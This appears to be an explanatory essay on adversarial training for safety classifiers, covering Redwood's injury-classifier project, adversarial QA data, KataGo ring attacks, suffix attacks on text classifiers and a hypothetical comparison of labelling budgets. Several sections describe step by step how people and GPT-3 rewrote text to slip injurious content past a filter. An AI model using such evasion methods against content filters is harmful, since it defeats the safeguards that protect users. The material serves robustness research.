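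Ziegler and colleagues attacked the classifier in three ways and retrained it after each. First, contractors typed a prompt and a continuation into a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit the snippet if they thought it injurious and the score fell below 5%. Next, GPT-3 paraphrased these snippets, and the team kept only the paraphrases that the classifier accepted. Finally, contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score. Clicking a word brought up plausible replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the score.

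| Attack | Training examples | Share that labellers called injurious |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Snippets written by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrases by GPT-3 | 12,514 | 21% |
| Rewrites with the tool | 4,904 | 62% |

The last column shows why the team needed human labels. Contractors were supposed to submit only snippets they thought were injurious, but labellers judged fewer than half of the handwritten ones to be so. If the team had assumed that every paraphrase still described an injury, about four in five of those labels would have been wrong. Many of the originals were also harmless, which explains part of this error rate. Selection probably explains some of the rest, because a paraphrase that no longer describes an injury is more likely to get past the classifier.

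People did most of the attacking, and an attempt to fine-tune a language model as the attacker was unsuccessful.

The researchers removed one ordinary snippet for every adversarial one they added, to make sure any improvement came from the kind of data and not the amount. Each classifier therefore trained on the same number of snippets, and by the end about 11% of them were adversarial.

Contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier with the tool, and 20 minutes without it. Against the final classifier, they needed 26 minutes with the tool and 44 without it. The 44-minute figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 67 minutes, but training seems to have roughly doubled the time needed, with or without the tool. The final classifier also did well against rewrites aimed at earlier versions. Rewrites aimed at the final classifier fooled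 the earlier versions nearly as often as they fooled the final one, so its remaining weaknesses were mostly old ones that training had not removed.

The failures also seemed to get milder. One researcher rated ten rewrites per classifier without knowing which classifier each had fooled. The worst rewrite that fooled the original classifier mentions the loss of a character's only hand, while the worst that fooled the final version only implies that a character's father has died. This is weak evidence because it comes from one rater and ten examples per classifier.

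Training on the failures made no visible difference on ordinary text. Every version of the classifier accepted two or three of the 2,447 injurious snippets in the main test set, so few that a real improvement could easily go undetected. Confirming that training had halved the failure rate would take dozens of failures, which would require a test set of a million snippets or more.

### The team's reassessment

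Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022) gives a much less favourable account. Random sampling still turned up failures, and adversarial training hadn't lowered their rate. A team member using the rewriting tools took about 40 minutes to produce a continuation that begins "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly". The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, below the final threshold of 0.18%, so the filter would have accepted it. The rest of the sentence is a garbled list about patrol vehicles and spying, which the generator would almost never write, but a classifier that had learned what counts as an injury would still have rejected the continuation.

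The team also found that the classifier had failed to learn from the adversarial examples. With the cut-off at 50%, it classified more than 99% of the held-out rewrites as safe, although labellers had judged most of them injurious. Redwood Research blames the model's small size (304 million parameters) and the small number of examples.

Another problem was that contractors were told to push the score as low as possible while keeping the snippet injurious, so they wrote borderline cases. A typical one only hints that somebody else's throat was slit, through a remark about how easy something had looked the day before. As a result, the classifier was trained on few blatant injuries of the kind it later missed. The team thinks it would have had a better chance of removing the worst failures if it had rewarded contractors for writing about severe injuries.

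Redwood thinks better choices might have produced better results, so it doesn't regard the project as proof that adversarial training fails. But it concludes that a team that makes many mistakes won't easily achieve high reliability.

### Learning the style of an attack

A classifier that calls nearly all the rewrites safe at a 50% cut-off can still be harder to fool. The filter's real threshold was far lower, so a small rise in the score is enough to reject a text. Redwood Research suspects that much of the measured gain came from such a rise, as the classifier learned to recognise signs of the attacks and give a higher score to any text that had them.

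A rough calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the rewriting tool leaves a trace, such as oddly chosen words. In the training data, about 10% of ordinary snippets were injurious, compared with 62% of the tool's rewrites. A classifier that can spot the trace, but has learned nothing new about injuries, can reduce its training error by multiplying the odds of injury for any snippet that has the trace by

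$$\frac{0.62/0.38}{0.10/0.90}\approx 15$$

A rewrite that used to score 0.05% now scores about 0.7%, which is still far below 50% but high enough for the filter to reject it. Contractors who use the same tool find the classifier much harder to fool. An ordinary sentence about the same injury has no trace of the tool, so it still scores 0.05% and gets through.

Redwood's results are consistent with this but don't prove it. The time needed to find a failure also doubled for contractors working without the tool, so the classifier can't have been reacting only to the tool's choice of words. But it had also trained on handwritten attacks, which may have had a recognisable style of their own.

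Smaller and more frequent batches might prevent the problem. Redwood updated the classifier only once while collecting rewrites with the final tool, and many contractors found a simple tactic and used it repeatedly. If the team had instead collected a few hundred rewrites, retrained, and repeated, the retrained classifier would have rejected snippets with the trace, so contractors could have succeeded only with snippets that lacked it. Once successful attacks matched ordinary text in style, the classifier would have had to learn from what the sentences described. However, a classifier could learn one trace after another for a long time before running out of them.

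### Questions written to fool a model

Studies of other language tasks give some idea of whether training on the failures found would help. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised experiment in which 741 workers wrote questions about short Wikipedia passages. Some workers earned a bonus for each question a model answered wrongly, while others wrote questions with no model to fool. Random assignment matters because workers who like trying to fool models might also write better questions.

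The researchers then built training sets with the same number of questions per passage. One contained ordinary questions, another contained only questions that had fooled the model, and a third contained a random sample of all the questions written by the bonus-seeking workers. The table shows the percentage of questions that RoBERTa, a language model, answered exactly right after training on questions written to fool a different model, BERT.

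| Training questions | Adversarial test from earlier work | NewsQA | TriviaQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 12.8% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Written to fool the model, random sample | 21.3% | 39.5% | 43.3% |
| Written to fool the model, successes only | 21.9% | 33.8% | 37.0% |

Training on questions written to fool a model helped on tests that were built the same way, and usually hurt on others. BERT did significantly better on 9 of 12 outside datasets when the researchers trained it on ordinary questions instead. Training on the adversarial questions often gave better results on DROP, but that dataset was also built adversarially.

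Keeping only the successes lowered performance on the two ordinary tests in the table and barely improved it on the adversarial one. One reason may be that the mix of subjects changed, with fewer questions about dates and people. Another may be wrong answers, since a question can count as a success because the worker's own answer is wrong, and other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions. A developer with an exploiting policy might therefore do better to train on a random sample of the policy's labelled outputs, including those the classifier judged correctly.

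In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested the kind of frequent model updates that Redwood later wished for. The model's task was to decide whether a statement follows from a paragraph. Over 20 rounds, three groups of workers wrote 550 statements per round about the same ten paragraphs. One group had no model to fool, one tried to fool a fixed model, and one tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Other workers checked every label.

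The models were tested on about 1,000 statements that experts had written without trying to fool a model. For the first four rounds, the model trained on ordinary statements was the most accurate. After 20 rounds, the model trained on statements written to fool the updated model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements. The model trained on statements written to fool the fixed model fell between the two. The best model was right 84.4% of the time, well short of the 93.2% that people managed.

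The adversarial statements also contained fewer clues to the answer. A model that saw only the statement, without the paragraph, guessed the answer correctly for 75% of ordinary statements and 70% of those aimed at the updated model. So attacking a model doesn't have to fill the data with such clues, at least when people write the attacks and must keep finding new ones.

Adversarial statements cost about twice as much as ordinary ones because workers took longer to write and check them. Wallace and colleagues still considered them better value for money in the long run, since accuracy with ordinary statements soon levelled off. Some of the benefit may have depended on the model that workers had been attacking. When the researchers trained a different model on the same data, errors fell by 16% instead of 26%.

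The gain was also limited to the ten paragraphs. On two standard tests that used other texts, all three groups' models did about as well as the model they started from. In both studies, then, adversarial data didn't reliably help on unfamiliar material. Their results differ on whether it hurts, perhaps because Wallace and colleagues collected hundreds of checked statements for each paragraph, while Kaushik and colleagues trained on only a few questions per passage.

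### Defending Go programs

Go provides a cleaner test because its labels come from the rules. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined whether training could protect KataGo from the attack that captures a large ring of its stones.

KataGo's developer had already tried to defend against the attack by starting a small share of the program's practice games from handwritten positions with such rings. The retrained program never lost to the original attacker. The researchers then trained that attacker further against the new program, using 8% as much computing as the defence had taken. The attacker's win rate rose from 0% to 92% with only a slight change of strategy. They also trained another attacker, which found a new way to get KataGo to give up two stones for a one-stone recapture that a rule against repeating positions forbids. This attacker won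 91% of its games at a setting where KataGo is already superhuman.

The researchers next alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker, and the attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the earlier attackers most of the time, but the last attacker won about 90% of games against it, and still won 42% when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. A new attacker that had never met the intermediate versions won 81% of games after less than 5% as much training as KataGo had received, but its win rate fell to 4% when KataGo examined eight times as many positions.

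Most of the successful attacks were still variations on the ring. The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them, but human players find the variations about equally easy to handle. KataGo didn't, and neither wrong labels nor a lack of new attacks can explain why. It seems to have learned to deal with particular rings without learning what they had in common.

This makes it less likely that frequent retraining will be enough, but may not rule it out, because each round used a single attacker developed from the previous one, so the attacks within a round were probably much alike. The attack step also took 18 times as much computing as the defence step. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing, and suggest that a program might become fully robust if it could train against a large enough collection of them.

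### New attacks on text classifiers

Recent work on text classifiers finds a similar limit, although the attacks that count as unfamiliar aren't always the ones one would expect. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers with 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters. Their main attack added a short string of optimised text to the end of an input. In each round they made 200 new attacks on the current classifier, added them to a pool, and retrained the classifier on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, usually with no loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs.

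The protection carried over to a weaker attack of the same general type. When the researchers moved the added text from the end of the input to 90% of the way through, the large classifiers kept most of their protection and the small ones kept less. When they moved it to the beginning, no classifier was reliably protected. The change of position is trivial to a person, so even the largest classifiers had learned something narrower than to ignore the strange text.

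Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, trained a spam filter on two kinds of altered message, tested it on seven others, and compared it with a filter trained on all nine. The two filters were within 2.3 percentage points of each other on attacks that resembled the first filter's training examples, but 19.8 points apart on messages with letters swapped for lookalikes from other alphabets.

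Salman and colleagues conclude that the training protects only against attacks of the same class, but the figures also support a more hopeful reading. The filter already caught at least 94% of the similar attacks before this training, so it had little room to improve on them. The share of lookalike-letter attacks it caught rose from 41.3% to 79.7%, even though the filter had never trained on them. This was the largest gain on any unfamiliar attack in the study, though the attacks it still missed remain a serious weakness.

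*Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026) separates the effect of training on attacks from the effect of extra training. It compares two copies of a model that reads a text and picks one of several options, such as a category for a customer's message. One copy trained on examples with attacks added, and the other, the control, trained on the same number of unaltered examples. New attacks that inserted a misleading sentence succeeded 33% of the time against the control and 3% against the copy trained on attacks. For new attacks that altered characters, the rates were 25% and 20%.

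Averages like these can make a defence look stronger than it is. The success rate against a model trained on attacks rose from 5% to 58% when an attacker could try 34 different insertions on each text and keep the best. The study used synthetic texts, labels from language models and a single base model, so the exact rates may not carry over to other systems.

### Comparing four uses of the same budget

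None of these experiments shows what an exploiting policy adds to the models a developer already has. To find out, a developer could start from one classifier and spend the same budget in four ways:

- **Random examples with human labels.** People label ordinary outputs from the generator, and the developer retrains the classifier on them.
- **The policy's examples with human labels.** People label outputs from an exploiting policy instead.
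- **The policy's examples with automatic labels.** The developer uses the same outputs, but takes the labels from a failure detector, such as a second classifier.
- **The detector alone.** The developer trains nothing and runs the detector beside the original classifier at deployment, rejecting whatever either of them rejects.

The budget has to include training the policy and the extra time people need for strange text. The retrained classifiers should also see the same total number of examples, as Redwood's did. Every filter should reject the same share of harmless text, because otherwise the strictest one would seem the most reliable. That share can easily change with the type of text. Khan and P set their detector to raise false alarms on 5% of clean inputs, but the rate was between 8% and 18% on new topics and languages.

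Earlier studies have made parts of this comparison. Kaushik and colleagues compared ordinary questions with adversarial ones, using people as the attackers. Bukharin and colleagues compared automatically labelled attacks against ensembles, a kind of detector. They didn't have people label the policy's outputs for training because they thought it would be expensive.

### An invented example

Suppose the budget pays for 10,000 human labels, and training the policy costs as much as 2,000 labels. People can then label either 10,000 random outputs or 8,000 of the policy's outputs. All the figures in this table are invented. The last two columns give the share of injurious snippets that each filter wrongly accepts.

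| Use of the budget | Failures per million ordinary outputs | Missed, same kind of attack | Missed, different kind of attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original classifier | 40 | 90% | 60% |
| Random examples, human labels | 36 | 85% | 57% |
| Policy's examples, human labels | 24 | 20% | 45% |
| Policy's examples, automatic labels | 34 | 25% | 58% |
| Detector alone | 30 | 30% | 50% |

People labelled the examples in both the second and third rows, so the drop from 36 failures to 24 is due to the choice of examples. That reduction is the benefit of the search after accounting for the resources spent on the policy.

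The two classifiers trained on the policy's examples used the same text, so the difference between 24 and 34 failures measures the benefit of human labels. If the detector were very accurate, the difference would almost vanish, and the developer could save the time people spend labeling.

Comparing the automatic labels with the detector alone tests Shlegeris's no-free-lunch argument, since both rely on the same source of judgement. The detector alone leaves 30 failures without any training, while training on the automatic labels leaves 34, so a developer who couldn't afford human labels would have no reason to train the policy. If the automatic labels had reduced failures to 20, the search would have been worthwhile even without human labels.

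Against a different kind of attack, the classifier trained with automatic labels is barely better than the original, as one would expect if it had mostly learned the policy's style. The column for the same kind of attack would be badly misleading by itself, because automatic labels look almost as good as human ones there, with 25% of injuries missed compared with 20% for human labels.

A stricter comparison would run the detector alongside every retrained classifier. The detector might have caught some of the 16 failures that human labels removed even without those labels, and this would show how many.

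### Choosing the tests

Attacks of a different kind have to come from a source other than the policy. People who have never seen the policy's outputs could write them, or the developer could train a new policy from a different generator. The Go results suggest also training a new attacker against each finished classifier, with the same budget. The developer could then compare how many outputs people have to label before they find the first failure in each classifier. KataGo did well against old attackers and badly against new ones, so a fixed collection of attacks would have made it look much safer than it was.

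Ordinary text is harder to test because failures are rare. In the invented example, even labelling a million random outputs would find only 36 failures for one classifier and 24 for the other, and chance could account for much of that gap. People only need to label the outputs that one classifier accepts and the other rejects, because a failure that both accept adds equally to both totals. If the two disagree on 5% of outputs, people need to label only a twentieth as many, and importance weighting could reduce that number further.

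The developer should also repeat each training run with several random seeds, because two runs on the same examples can differ by a few failures per million, which is as large as some of the differences in the table. Wallace and colleagues trained five models on each set of data.
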